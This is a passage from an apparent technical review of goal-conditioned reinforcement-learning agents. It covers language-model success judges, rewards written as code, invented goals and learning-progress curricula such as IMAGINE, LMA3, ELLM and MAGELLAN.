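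False positives can do lasting damage in LMA3. If the judge wrongly accepts a sequence shorter than the stored one, the agent discards the one that worked.

One remedy is to set a higher confidence threshold for reporting success. *VLAW* (2026), which trained robot policies with the help of a vision-language model, found that the model reported success too often when it answered yes or no directly. Counting an attempt as a success only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8 significantly reduced false positives. A stricter threshold will usually miss more real successes, but this can be worthwhile for rare goals. For instance, if a threshold cut false positives to 1% and raised false negatives to 30%, about 79% of the reported successes in the example above would be real.

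### Reward functions written as code

A language model can also write the test once, as a program, instead of judging every attempt. A test for "open the fridge" might check whether the simulator's variable for the fridge door is set to open. After that, each check is fast and takes almost no compute, and the same attempt always gets the same result.

*Autotelic LLM-Based Exploration for Goal-Conditioned RL* (Pourcel, Carta and colleagues, 2024) uses this approach in an autotelic agent. A language model writes each goal directly as code for a reward function, guided by estimates of the goal's difficulty and learnability. In preliminary experiments, a higher proportion of its goals were learnable than with an adapted version of an earlier method, OMNI-EPIC. However, the reward function for a learnable goal can still test for the wrong thing. If the program for "open the fridge" rewarded opening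 any door, an agent could quickly learn to satisfy it without touching the fridge.

Programs can also measure partial progress. In *Automated Rewards via LLM-Generated Progress Functions* (2024), a language model writes a function that returns a separate number for each part of a task. For a task with a two-handled cup, one number tracks the grip on the handles and the other tracks the cup's rotation.

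All of these programs need variables with a clear meaning, such as an object's position or whether a door is open. Simulators provide these variables, but a robot with only a camera lacks them.

### Goals that depend on the whole attempt

For a compound goal such as "grow green mouse then grow blue rose", the last state may not show whether the agent succeeded, because the mouse and the rose both end up bigger whichever grew first. A judge for such goals needs a record of the attempt, which LMA3's judge has. Its prompt includes the goal "move north, then move south" with a record that ends just after the player moves north, so the correct answer is no. A program with a little memory can also judge such goals. For example, it could note when the mouse grows and give the reward only if the rose grows later.

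A judge that checks each part of a combined instruction separately can still miss successes. If it recognises 91% of successes on each of two parts, and its errors are independent, it will recognise only about 83% of the attempts that completed both. The builder also has to check that the parts were completed in the right order.

Seeing earlier moments of an attempt also helps a model judge single tasks on video. Chen (2026), in *RoboJev*, trained a vision-language model to judge robot recordings from ten images spread over the attempt. On robots from labs not in its robot training data, the model scored a random success above a random failure 89.0% of the time with ten images and 77.6% with only the final one, where guessing gives 50%. Even ten images can miss a brief spill or contact, and long tasks such as stirring and folding remained difficult.

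### How accurate are judges that watch video?

Vision-language models improved as judges during 2026, but their accuracy still depends heavily on the scene. In January, *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 2,831 robot episodes. Each model used a video to rate the robot's progress on an instruction on a scale of 1 to 5. GPT-5 was off by 0.81 points on average, but its average error ranged from about 0.3 on some sets of recordings to nearly 1.4 on another. RoboReward 8B, a small model that the team had trained for this purpose, had the lowest average error, at 0.67.

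Most robot datasets contain almost only successes, so Lee and colleagues had to create failures. They kept the video of a success and changed the instruction, which is relabelling in reverse. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a failure for "clean the pot on the stove". They also cut videos off before the robot had finished. Without these artificial failures, the average error of a smaller version of the model rose from 0.85 to 1.45.

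Chen's tests from October 2026 include newer models. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on successes and the accuracy on failures:

| Judge | Images per attempt | SO-101 robot arm | Other labs and robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 4 | 93.3% | 77.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 | 92.8% | 79.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 91.9% | 73.9% |
| RoboJev | 10, plus final views from other cameras | 95.2% | 78.2% |

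RoboJev had more images and had also trained on other recordings of the SO-101 arm, so the table does not show that it is the better judge. The three general models had no such training and still did much worse on the second set, which suggests that those recordings are harder to judge. Some videos do not show whether the robot reached the goal. A person who labelled 200 public robot videos found the outcome unclear in 65.

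An accuracy of 79% is too low for rare goals. If a judge with that accuracy made errors equally often on successes and failures, and 5% of the attempts it judged succeeded, only about one in six of its reported successes would be real.

### Training on a faulty judge

During training, a judge's mistakes can matter more than its average accuracy suggests. If an agent happens on a behaviour that the judge wrongly accepts, the agent is rewarded and repeats it, so an error that was rare in the test recordings can become common.

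Hand-written rewards can go wrong in a similar way. In *GoalLadder*, Zakharov and Whiteson (2025) used the simulator's own reward to train a simulated robot arm to open a drawer. The arm sometimes learned to reach the drawer but not to pull the handle.

Lee and colleagues measured how the choice of judge affects training on a real robot arm. They trained it on two tasks, with rewards from a person or from one of two models, and then tested each result in 20 trials:

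| Source of rewards | Put the toy monkey on the towel | Open the drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

The arm learned much less from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which had also been the less accurate model on recorded videos. These success rates cannot show whether the arm exploited the judge's mistakes or received rewards too unreliable to learn from. Telling which happened would require checking whether the judge's scores kept rising during training while a person's scores did not. Chen warns that a robot could exploit errors in RoboJev's rewards, but he had not yet trained a robot with them.

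In simulation, Lee and colleagues found that robots learned more slowly from a reward model that predicted only success or failure than from one that predicted progress. The robots learned well from the simulator's true success-or-failure rewards, so the slower learning came from the model's errors, not from the format.

An autotelic agent may also fail to detect its judge's errors, because it uses the same judge to measure its own progress. LMA3 used the language model's verdicts to measure how well the agent had mastered the goals it discovered, so those success rates include the judge's errors. The test on 69 kitchen goals is stronger evidence because it used hand-written checks.

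GoalLadder reduces the effect of a vision-language model's errors by combining many of its judgments. The model compares two images at a time and picks the one that looks closer to the goal. Each image has a chess-style rating that rises when the model picks it and falls when the model picks the other image. The agent earns more reward the closer it gets to the top-rated image. Across seven simulated control tasks, GoalLadder succeeded about 95% of the time, compared with about 45% for the next best method that used a vision-language model.

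Repeated comparisons average out random errors, but not errors that the model makes every time. The method also assumes that one image can show success, so it can't judge goals that depend on the order of events. An agent with many goals would also need many comparisons. GoalLadder needed about 4,500 to learn each robot task, so LMA3's 9,000 goal descriptions would take about 40 million at the same rate.

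## Inventing goals the agent has never achieved

Relabelling can only give an agent goals that it has already reached. To pursue new ones, the agent has to compose a goal description itself, attempt the goal, and rely on its reward function to detect success. IMAGINE composes new descriptions by swapping words between known ones. Several later agents get them from a language model instead.

### Swapping words between known goals

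Colas and colleagues based IMAGINE's rule on construction grammar, a theory in which children first copy whole phrases and then learn which words can replace each other. The rule looks for pairs of known goals that differ by a single word. It treats those two words as interchangeable and swaps them in other goals. Worked by hand, it gives results like these:

1. "Grasp red lion" and "grow red lion" differ only in the verb, so "grasp" and "grow" become interchangeable.
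2. Swapping the verb in "grasp green tree" gives "grow green tree". The partner never describes this outcome, but the agent can achieve it.
3. Swapping the verb in "grasp red lamp" gives "grow red lamp", which is impossible.
4. "Grasp any cat" and "grasp red cat" make "any" and "red" interchangeable, which turns "grasp any blue thing" into "grasp red blue thing".

The rule uses no information about grammar or word meanings. It removes any goal the partner has already described and keeps the rest as imagined goals. From then on, the agent draws half of its goals from the known list and half from the imagined one.

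Once the agent has heard every description its partner can give, the rule produces 136 new goals:

| Kind of imagined goal | Example | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Achievable | "grow green tree" | 56 |
| Growing furniture or supplies | "grow red lamp" | 56 |
| Zones that do not exist in Playground's grammar | "go left top" | 12 |
| Ungrammatical | "grasp red blue thing" | 12 |

All 56 achievable goals are among the 64 held-out goals. The other eight held-out goals contain the word "flower", which the agent never hears and so cannot swap in.

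### Coverage and precision

Colas and colleagues describe any method of inventing goals with two numbers:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{held-out goals that the method invents}}{\text{all held-out goals}}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\text{invented goals that are achievable}}{\text{all invented goals}}$$

The word-swapping rule has a coverage of 56/64, or 87.5%. Its published precision is 0.45, which matches 56/124 and so seems to leave out the 12 ungrammatical sentences. Including them lowers precision to 0.41.

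To find out which number matters more, the researchers altered the rule's output in four ways and trained ten agents with each version. They compared these agents with others that could not imagine goals.

| Version | What changed | Significant gain on held-out goals? |
|---|---|---|
| Word-swapping rule | Nothing | Yes |
| Low coverage | A random half of the imagined goals removed | Yes |
| Low precision | A random string of words added for every imagined goal outside the held-out set | No |
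| Oracle | Exactly the 64 held-out goals | Yes |
| Random | Every imagined goal replaced by a random string of words | No |

The unaltered rule did as well as the oracle, although more than half of its goals were useless. Halving the coverage did little harm because agents that had practised growing some plants did about as well on plants they had never set as goals.

The low-precision result shows that nonsense goals can cancel the benefit of imagination, but it does not show that sensible but impossible goals like "grow red lamp" do the same. The goals that Colas and colleagues added were random strings of words. The ordinary rule already produced 56 sensible but impossible goals and still matched the oracle.

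Colas and colleagues suggest that an agent could try to filter out nonsensical goals by training several reward functions and comparing their outputs. The outputs should be similar for "grow green tree", whose meaning follows from known goals, and should conflict for "grasp red blue thing". The researchers left this idea for future work.

### What imagined goals did for exploration

Imagined goals also changed what the agent tried. Colas and colleagues measured this by counting "interesting interactions", meaning behaviour that a person watching would take for a deliberate attempt at something. The count covers the last 600 episodes:

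$$\text{I2C} = \sum_{i \in I} \; \sum_{t=1}^{600} \delta_{i,t}$$

Here *I* is a set of interactions, and δ<sub>i,t</sub> is 1 if interaction *i* happened in episode *t* and 0 otherwise. An interaction counts even if the agent was pursuing a different goal. The researchers used three sets:

- **Training interactions** match the goals that the partner describes.
- **Held-out interactions** match the goals that the partner never describes.
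- **Extra interactions** consist of bringing food or water to furniture or to other supplies, which never achieves anything in Playground.

Agents that used the word-swapping rule produced more held-out and extra interactions than agents without imagination, and about as many training interactions. The low-coverage, low-precision and oracle versions also increased the held-out count. However, agents with the low-precision version spent so many episodes on meaningless goals that they produced fewer training interactions than agents without imagination.

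Part of the increase in held-out interactions comes from the test's design, because the rule makes the agent pursue many of those same goals. The measure also counts total interactions regardless of their variety, so an agent that watered one kind of plant 500 times would score as high as one that tried 50 different interactions ten times each.

The extra interactions are more informative, since neither the partner nor the reward function encourages them. The word-swapping rule increased them, but the oracle did not because its list contains only achievable goals. Agents using the rule brought water to lamps and doors, which Colas and colleagues compare to a child feeding a doll. Watering furniture is wasted effort in Playground, where furniture never grows, but an agent that does not know the rules of its world can only learn this by trying.

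To the researchers' surprise, the low-coverage agents produced more held-out interactions than agents with the full rule, although they had only half as many imagined goals. They probably did so because they practised each goal more often and became more reliable at it. This suggests that an agent with many imagined goals also needs a good way to choose between them.

### A language model that combines mastered goals

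IMAGINE's rule swaps one word for another, so it cannot join two tasks into one. It would also achieve little in CookingWorld, the text-based kitchen where LMA3 learns. *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models* gives the example of an agent that knows how to cut an apple, pick up an apple and cut parsley. The rule could add "pick up the parsley", but many other swaps would give nonsense such as "open the parsley".

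LMA3 asks a language model for larger goals instead. For the first 4,000 episodes, the agent practises only goals that the model has found in its earlier attempts. After that, each episode begins with a new proposal:

1. The agent gives the model a record of its last episode, which shows what the kitchen contains, and a list of up to 60 goals it has reached before.
2. The model proposes a new goal and picks two to four goals from the list as subgoals.
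3. The agent replays the action sequence it has stored for each subgoal, in order.
4. The agent spends any remaining steps on random actions, favouring those it has rarely tried.

For example, the model proposed "rearrange the yellow apple and yellow potato inside the kitchen cupboard". Its four subgoals were to pick up the apple, take the potato, and put each in the cupboard. If the agent achieves such a goal, the goal can join the list and become a subgoal of a larger goal.

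In one episode out of five, on average, the agent cuts the last subgoal's sequence short at a random point, which adds some variety to what would otherwise be exact repetition. The design resembles Go-Explore, an earlier method in which an agent returns to a place it has reached before and then explores from there.

The model was gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, a March 2023 version of ChatGPT that much stronger models have long since replaced. The roughly 9,000 goal descriptions that LMA3 collected came from relabelling finished attempts, so they are weak evidence of how well its goal generator works. Adding the generator increased their variety only slightly.

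The test on 69 kitchen goals written by people points the same way. These are the scores after the search with the exact relabeller, averaged over five runs:

| Version | Share of the 69 goals |
|---|---|
| Full LMA3 | 0.98 |
| Without the elaborate sample descriptions | 0.99 |
| Without the elaborate descriptions or the goal generator | 0.98 |
| Without the elaborate descriptions or step-by-step reasoning | 0.96 |
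| Trained directly on the 69 goals with hand-written rewards | 1.00 |

An agent that never invented goals thus performed as well as one that invented them. Most of the 69 goals require one action on one object, such as slicing a potato, and an agent can find these without composing anything.

One goal on the list, following the recipe in the kitchen's cookbook, is much longer than the others. The agent has to fetch cilantro and parsley from the fridge, find the knife, slice the parsley, and prepare and eat the meal. It succeeded in two of the five runs of the full LMA3 and three of the five runs without the elaborate descriptions. Both versions had the goal generator, and the paper mentions no success for the version without it. This is only weak evidence that the generator helps with long goals, because the paper also mentions no success for the version without step-by-step reasoning, which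 had the generator.

The proposed goals were repetitive. Nearly all the complex ones were recipes that differed in their ingredients or in some property, such as being vegetarian or colourful. The researchers attribute this to the environment, a single small kitchen with little else to do. LMA3 also replays memorised actions, so it can achieve a composed goal only if the stored sequences still work when run one after another. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the agent could achieve the same goal in a different kitchen.

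### Using language to explore for another purpose

IMAGINE and LMA3 learn a collection of skills for its own sake. Other agents use goals stated in language to explore, so that they can later succeed at a task someone else has set. Mu, Zhong and colleagues (*Improving Intrinsic Exploration with Language Abstractions*, 2022) built such an agent, L-AMIGo, for games that print short messages about what has happened.

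In L-AMIGo, a teacher network picks a goal from the messages that have appeared so far, and a student network tries to make that message appear again. The teacher receives a reward if the student takes more than a set number of steps to reach the goal, and a penalty if the student reaches it sooner or never does. This threshold rises by one step each time the student completes ten goals in a row at the current difficulty. The teacher also learns to predict which messages are possible from a given starting point, because the student can't achieve a goal like "go to the red door" in a room without a red door.

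In one set of tasks, the agent had to fetch a ball from a locked room. The teacher first proposed opening any door, then opening doors of particular colours, then picking up and moving the key, and finally picking up the ball. In a harder game with a minotaur, the teacher for a while proposed throwing stones at the monster, which does not work, before it settled on using a magic wand.

Mu and colleagues compared L-AMIGo with AMIGo, an otherwise similar agent whose goals are map coordinates. L-AMIGo's average score over 13 tasks was 47% higher. Its advantage tended to grow with the size of the world, because a larger map adds many positions but few messages. AMIGo did better on one of the easier minotaur tasks.

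Part of the gain came from the meaning of the words. L-AMIGo's average score was 0.27 higher than AMIGo's, and it fell by 0.20 when the researchers replaced each message with an arbitrary code. When goals are sentences, an agent that can go to the yellow door can more easily learn to go to the red one. A second method in the same study, which gives a bonus for unfamiliar messages, did about as well with codes as with sentences.

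L-AMIGo does not invent goals, however, because it can only choose messages it has already seen. The student also has to reproduce the exact message. Mu and colleagues say this approach would fail in a game with unlimited messages, many of which mean the same thing.

### Suggestions based on the current scene

*Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (Du, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) introduced ELLM, which can pursue goals it has never seen. At every step, a program describes the scene and a language model suggests what to do next. The agent earns a reward if a caption of its latest action is similar enough to one of the suggestions. It can earn this reward only once per episode for each goal, a limit the researchers found essential.

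Du and colleagues tested ELLM in Crafter, the two-dimensional survival game that Craftax reimplements. They replaced the game's all-purpose "do" action with specific combinations of verbs and nouns, including absurd ones such as "eat zombie". This gave the agent many pointless things to try, and the language model a chance to rule them out. They then sorted the model's suggestions into four groups:

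| Kind of goal | Share of suggestions | Share of rewarded goals |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible and achievable | 64.9% | 66.5% |
| Against common sense | 16.4% | 32.4% |
| Unsuited to the current scene | 13.6% | 1.1% |
| Impossible in the game | 5.0% | 0% |

Impossible goals did little damage because the agent never earned a reward for them. Goals that went against common sense were a bigger problem, accounting for about a third of the rewarded goals.

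Even so, ELLM reached about six of Crafter's achievements, such as placing a crafting table, per episode. Agents that only sought novelty reached fewer than three, and an agent with a perfect list of sensible goals reached about nine. When the researchers then trained agents on seven separate tasks, only those that explored with ELLM had some success on all of them.

The model's omissions did more harm than its silly suggestions. Its suggestions never included making a wooden pickaxe, so the agent received no encouragement to learn that skill. ELLM could tolerate some loss of precision, but gaps in its coverage could be permanent. IMAGINE could make up for lower coverage because what it learned about one plant carried over to others, but there are no tasks similar enough to crafting a pickaxe for the skill to carry over in the same way.

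A second test, in a simulated house, shows that the agent's learning depends heavily on the model's knowledge. The agent had to tidy misplaced objects, and the model answered yes or no to whether each object belonged in each place. Its accuracy on correct placements ranged from 50% to 87.5% across four rooms, and the agent learned much better in the two rooms where the model was most accurate.

The quality of the captions also affects performance. When Du and colleagues replaced the exact captions of actions with those of a trained captioning model, the agent earned rewards for things it had not done, and its performance fell but remained fairly good.

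Calling a language model at every step is expensive. In *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) instead had the model write a reusable program that turns any scene into a ranked list of goals. In a preliminary version, these goals had no visible effect during the first two million steps. The final version also blocks actions that do not serve the current goals, and it matched or beat ELLM in Crafter and in the classic version of Craftax. The Craftax comparison is not quite fair to ELLM, because Qi and colleagues called ELLM's language model only once every 200 steps to save time and money.

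### Training on tasks that a large model proposes

More recent systems combine these elements at a larger scale. One large model proposes tasks, a model scores the attempts, and the agent trains on the results. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Proposer-Agent-Evaluator (PAE)*, did this for agents that browse the web:

1. The proposer receives the name of a website, such as Amazon, and writes tasks that people might want to do there.
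2. The agent attempts each task by looking at screenshots, clicking and typing, for up to ten steps.
3. The evaluator looks at the last three screenshots and the agent's answer, and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure.
4. The agent trains to imitate its own successful attempts.

The agents were versions of LLaVA, an open model that takes images and text. Before this practice, they had learned from demonstrations by a stronger model, Claude 3 Sonnet. Zhou and colleagues tested them on tasks that the proposer had not seen, and also on websites the agent had not visited during practice. The table gives success rates in percent:

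| Agent | Proposer and evaluator | WebVoyager (13 live websites) | WebArena Easy (3 simulated websites) | Unvisited websites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, before practice | – | 14.9 | 18.0 | 9.1 |
| Small, after practice | Claude 3 Sonnet | 22.3 | 24.6 | 16.3 |
| Small, after practice | Qwen2VL-7B | 21.7 | 23.1 | 13.7 |
| Large, before practice | – | 22.2 | – | 16.1 |
| Large, after practice | Claude 3 Sonnet | 33.0 | – | 21.4 |

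The WebArena Easy scores are the most trustworthy, because programs checked the results. On WebVoyager, Claude 3 Sonnet judged success in both training and testing, although its judgments differed from a person's in only 8.6% of cases. All of these models date from 2024 and are much weaker than current ones.

Qwen2VL-7B completed only 1.4% of the WebVoyager tasks itself, yet the tasks it proposed and its verdicts on whether the small agent had succeeded helped that agent almost as much as those of Claude 3 Sonnet. The agent was therefore not just copying a more skilled model during practice. Thinking of a plausible shopping task and recognising a full basket are both easier than finding the product.

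The agent's results also depended on the form of the evaluator. When Claude 3 Sonnet wrote programs to check for success, it often made up web addresses that the agent was supposed to reach, which made most of the tasks impossible. When it judged every step instead of the outcome, its judgments were too lenient, and the agent performed worse after practice than before.

SIMA 2, the game-playing agent from Google DeepMind, uses Gemini models in the same roles. Here too, proposing tasks is easier than carrying them out. Without training on game actions, Gemini Pro completed only 7.0% of the tasks in a set of games. The SIMA Team asks the proposer for tasks the agent can probably achieve from its current position. The proposer also receives the agent's recent scores, which lets it focus on weak skills. SIMA 2 struggled with the crafting menu in the game ASKA, which looks very different from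 those in the training games, until the proposer had it practice repeatedly.

The contribution of the proposed tasks is hard to judge because the team measured the two kinds of training differently. It used Gemini's scores to test training on a fixed list of tasks, and progress through the game to test training on proposed tasks. Nobody measured how far the agent trained on the fixed list would have progressed. In another experiment, SIMA 2 practised in city scenes generated by Genie 3, a model that creates interactive worlds, and then improved on most tasks in natural landscapes. That experiment used a prepared set of tasks, so it shows that practice helps but does not test whether inventing tasks does.

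Zhou and colleagues' results have a similar gap, because they compared their agents with versions trained only on demonstrations, not with versions that had practised on tasks written by people. The small agent's gain of 6.6 points on WebArena Easy therefore combines the effects of practice and of invented tasks. A direct test would train two copies of an agent for the same number of attempts, one on a fixed list of tasks written by people and the other on proposed tasks, and then test both on the same new tasks. IMAGINE's experiments come closest to this, since the agents without imagination practised only the goals their partner described.

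Developers of agents that operate ordinary computer programs now also use language models to write training tasks. In *CUA-Gym* (2026), a model writes each instruction and a description of the files and settings it requires, then writes the program that sets them up. The model's prompt rules out trivial tasks, such as entering a single formula in a spreadsheet. A person still describes the mix of tasks, so the system does not choose what kinds of tasks to create.

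The usefulness of invented tasks depends on how accurately the agent's attempts are judged. Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, trained computer-use agents on the verdicts of a vision-language model that was given only the final screenshot. They adjusted the rewards to account for the chance that a verdict was wrong. Over three benchmarks, the success rate rose by an average of 12.6 percentage points. Training on the unadjusted verdicts gave about 7.5 of those points, and the adjustment added the other 5.1.

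## Choosing which goal to practise next

An agent whose goals are sentences soon has more goals than it can practise. LMA3, for example, collected nearly one new goal description per practice episode. Many of an agent's goals may also be impossible, and at first it cannot tell which. It therefore needs a rule for choosing which goals to practise.

### Three rules for choosing

The simplest rule is to choose uniformly among the known goals. The other two rules depend on competence, the agent's current probability of reaching a given goal. The first favours goals of intermediate competence, which the agent reaches about half the time. The second favours goals with high learning progress, which is the change in competence over a stretch of training.

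Ideally, the agent would know how much the next *k* episodes of practice on a goal *g* would improve it:

$$\text{LP}(g) = C_{t+k}(g) - C_t(g)$$

Here *C<sub>t</sub>*(*g*) is the agent's competence on *g* after *t* episodes. Since the agent cannot observe its future competence, it uses its recent past as a guide:

$$\text{ALP}(g) = |C_t(g) - C_{t-k}(g)|$$

The absolute value sends the agent back to goals it has started to forget as well as goals it is learning. The three rules treat the same goals quite differently:

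| Goal | Uniform choice | Intermediate competence | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already mastered | As often as any other | Rarely | Rarely, unless competence falls |
| Improving quickly | As often as any other | Often, when success is near 50% | Often |
| Depends on luck and succeeds half the time | As often as any other | Often | Rarely |
| Impossible | As often as any other | Rarely | Rarely |
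| Possible but never reached | As often as any other | Rarely | Rarely |

The last two rows show a weakness of both competence-based rules. An impossible goal and one the agent is about to learn can have the same record of failures. Agents that use these rules therefore usually pick some goals at random.

### Intermediate competence in ScienceWorld

Teodorescu and colleagues tested the second rule in their simulated kitchen, where the hard goals all require the agent to obtain water first. Their best agent differed from the basic one in three ways:

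- It favoured goals of intermediate competence.
- After each attempt, it took five random actions.
- After each attempt, it had a 50% chance of choosing another goal and continuing from where it was, which the researchers call goal chaining.

The last two changes let the agent use one goal as a stepping stone to another. An agent that has just filled a container with water, for example, is well placed to discover ice. The table gives average scores over ten runs, with standard deviations:

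| Choice of goals | Random actions afterwards | Goal chaining | All goals | Hard goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | No | No | 71.9 ± 16.5 | 50.5 ± 47.5 |
| Uniform | Yes | No | 80.2 ± 12.4 | 59.1 ± 44.5 |
| Uniform | No | Yes | 63.6 ± 19.5 | 38.2 ± 45.0 |
| Uniform | Yes | Yes | 77.8 ± 8.8 | 55.5 ± 43.6 |
| Intermediate competence | Yes | Yes | 87.3 ± 5.0 | 76.4 ± 36.5 |

The best agent scored 15.4 points more than the basic one, but only part of this gain came from its choice of goals. The agent in the fourth row is a fairer comparison because it differs from the best agent only in how it chooses goals. The best agent scored 9.5 points more than this one, with a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. On hard goals the gain is 20.9 points, but the standard error is about 18, so this is weak evidence. Scores on hard goals vary widely because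 most runs learned either nearly all of these goals or nearly none.

Random actions alone raised the overall score and chaining alone lowered it, but both changes are small compared with the variation between runs.

There is also a problem with the formula that Teodorescu and colleagues printed for the weight of a goal with competence *c*:

$$w_g = \alpha \exp\left(\frac{(c - 0.5)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right) + \beta, \qquad \alpha = 1, \; \beta = 0.2$$

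The exponent is positive, so the weight is lowest at *c* = 0.5 and highest for goals the agent always or never reaches, which is the opposite of what the text describes. With σ = 0.2, a goal the agent reaches half the time would get a weight of 1.2, and one it never reaches would get about 23. A minus sign in the exponent would reduce the second weight to about 0.24. The missing sign is probably a misprint, but the paper gives only an anonymised link to its code, so it is unclear which version the experiments used.

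In another test, the researchers gave an agent the partner's 14 goals plus 100 nonsense goals, each consisting of "a substance called" and a made-up word. The agent chose among them uniformly, so about 88% of its attempts were at nonsense goals. It scored 67.7, not significantly below the basic agent's 71.9. Those attempts were still useful because relabelling turned them into practice for real goals.

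This seems to conflict with IMAGINE, where random strings of words cancelled the benefit of imagined goals. One possible reason is that the nonsense goals in ScienceWorld closely resembled a real one, "a substance called water". The IMAGINE experiments also used a different measure, success on goals that the partner never described.

*Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* compared three rules for choosing among 256 goals in Craftax, with five runs of each version. Agents that favoured learning progress, which the ScienceWorld study did not test, reached a higher average success rate than agents that chose uniformly or favoured intermediate difficulty.

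### MAGELLAN: predicting progress from the goal's text

Learning progress is hard to measure when there are many goals. If an agent has 25,000 goals, testing each one once takes 25,000 episodes, and one attempt is too few to estimate the probability of success well. The agent could instead record results only for the goals it practises, but over 500,000 episodes of uniform choice it would try each goal just 20 times. These records would also miss improvement from practising similar goals. A person could sort the goals into groups and track each group's average, but this requires knowing in advance which goals belong together.

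Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, trained a language model to predict competence from the text of the goal. Because the model represents similar goals in similar ways, a result on one goal also changes its predictions for others. The agent is the Flan-T5 agent from the same group's earlier work on relabelling. MAGELLAN adds a second copy of the model and works as follows:

1. **Read the goal.** The copy receives the same text as the agent, which states the goal and lists the objects in the scene.
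2. **Predict competence.** A small network turns the model's output into a probability of success.
3. **Learn from results.** Training on the latest 5,000 episodes moves the prediction up after a success and down after a failure, with more weight on recent episodes.
4. **Compare with the past.** MAGELLAN stores the last 100 versions of the predictor and compares the newest with the oldest.
5. **Choose.** The agent picks a goal with a probability proportional to the difference.

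As a formula, the estimated progress on a goal is

$$\text{ALP}(g) = |C_{\text{now}}(g) - C_{\text{earlier}}(g)|$$

At first the agent chooses all its goals at random. The random share then falls to 20% and stays there.

Suppose an agent has just three goals. It has mastered the first but is getting slightly worse at it, it is learning the second, and the third is impossible because the scene contains no water:

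| Goal | Earlier competence | Competence now | Progress | Share by progress | Final share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp rabbit | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.06 | 20% | 22.7% |
| Grow carrot | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.24 | 80% | 70.7% |
| Grow coyote, without water | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | 0% | 6.7% |

The progress values add up to 0.30, so "grow carrot" gets 0.24/0.30, or 80%, of the choices based on progress. These make up 80% of all choices, so "grow carrot" gets 64% of all choices this way. The other 20% are random and split evenly among the three goals, which adds about 6.7% to each.

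### The Little-Zoo experiments

Gaven and colleagues tested MAGELLAN in Little-Zoo, a text-based world derived from Playground. Every scene has four objects, drawn from furniture, plants, herbivores, carnivores and water. The agent grows a plant by watering a seed, a herbivore by feeding it a grown plant, and a carnivore by feeding it a grown herbivore. Each goal combines an instruction with a scene, so "Grow lion" is possible with water, a carrot seed, a baby cow and a baby lion, but impossible if a desk replaces any of them.

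The experiment used 25,000 goals:

| Kind of goal | Share | Fewest actions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 80% | – |
| Grasp an object | 16% | 2 |
| Grow a plant | 3.2% | 4 |
| Grow a herbivore | 0.7% | 7 |
| Grow a carnivore | 0.1% | 10 |

An agent that chose uniformly for 500,000 episodes would spend about 400,000 of them on impossible goals and only about 500 on growing carnivores.

The researchers trained agents for that long with four methods, using eight runs of each. MAGELLAN reached a success rate of at least 90% in every category without expert groups, which neither uniform choice nor a separate record for each goal achieved. The agent with separate records tended to stay with one kind of goal before moving to the next, while MAGELLAN started on herbivores soon after plants.

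The fourth method, which tracked progress for groups of goals that a person had defined, learned faster than MAGELLAN. It had a large advantage because one of its five groups contained all the impossible goals, so when it picked a group at random, it got an impossible goal only a fifth of the time, compared with four fifths for MAGELLAN's random choices. A developer could rarely define such groups for goals stated in ordinary language.

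MAGELLAN depends on those random choices to find a new kind of goal that the agent can learn. In the complete Little-Zoo, 92% of the roughly 19.5 million goals are impossible. Gaven and colleagues lowered this share for their experiments because random choice found learnable goals too slowly with the computing power they had. Their results therefore provide little evidence about how MAGELLAN would perform in worlds where possible goals are much rarer.

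The predictor also had to learn which goals belong together. When the researchers kept the language model's internal representation fixed and trained only the small network on top, the agent mastered no category beyond growing plants. When the predictor and the policy shared trainable weights, the agent mastered categories up to growing herbivores. With separate weights, it mastered all four categories, and the predictor grouped many impossible goals by their missing object.

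In another experiment, the researchers replaced all of a partly trained agent's goals with new ones from the same categories. If the agent was making progress on carnivores when the goals were replaced, MAGELLAN recognised similar goals in the new set, and the agent learned roughly as fast as with expert groups. If the agent was making no progress on any goal, MAGELLAN had no earlier progress to apply to the new goals, and the agent found learnable goals sooner with expert groups. *HERAKLES* (2025) describes a later agent that also uses MAGELLAN to choose its goals.

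### Predicting success on a new instruction

MAGELLAN can estimate competence on a goal the agent has never tried. Gaven and colleagues compared these predictions with the agents' actual success rates on held-out goals, and averaged the error over training:

| Unseen goals | MAGELLAN | Separate record for each goal | Expert groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Grow plant | 0.05 | 0.78 | 0.03 |
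| Grow herbivore | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| Grow carnivore | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.28 |
| Mean | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.09 |

Prediction error measures how accurately a method estimates the agent's success rate, not how often the agent succeeds. Separate records contain nothing about an unseen goal, so that method predicts a success rate of 0. Its error of 0.98 on unseen grasping goals therefore means that the agent succeeded at about 98% of them. Its prediction for growing carnivores was perfect only because the agent never learned to grow one.

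MAGELLAN made the opposite mistake on carnivores, overestimating how well the agent would do on new carnivore goals after practising similar ones. This kind of error could make an agent neglect goals it still needs to practise, since a steady, high prediction shows no learning progress. The expert groups led to the same overestimate, so sorting goals into the right categories did not prevent it.

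The held-out goals were new combinations of instructions and scenes from the same four categories. The test therefore shows that MAGELLAN can extend its predictions of competence to new goals within these categories, but leaves open whether it can do so for a new kind of task.

### Goals with no record of success

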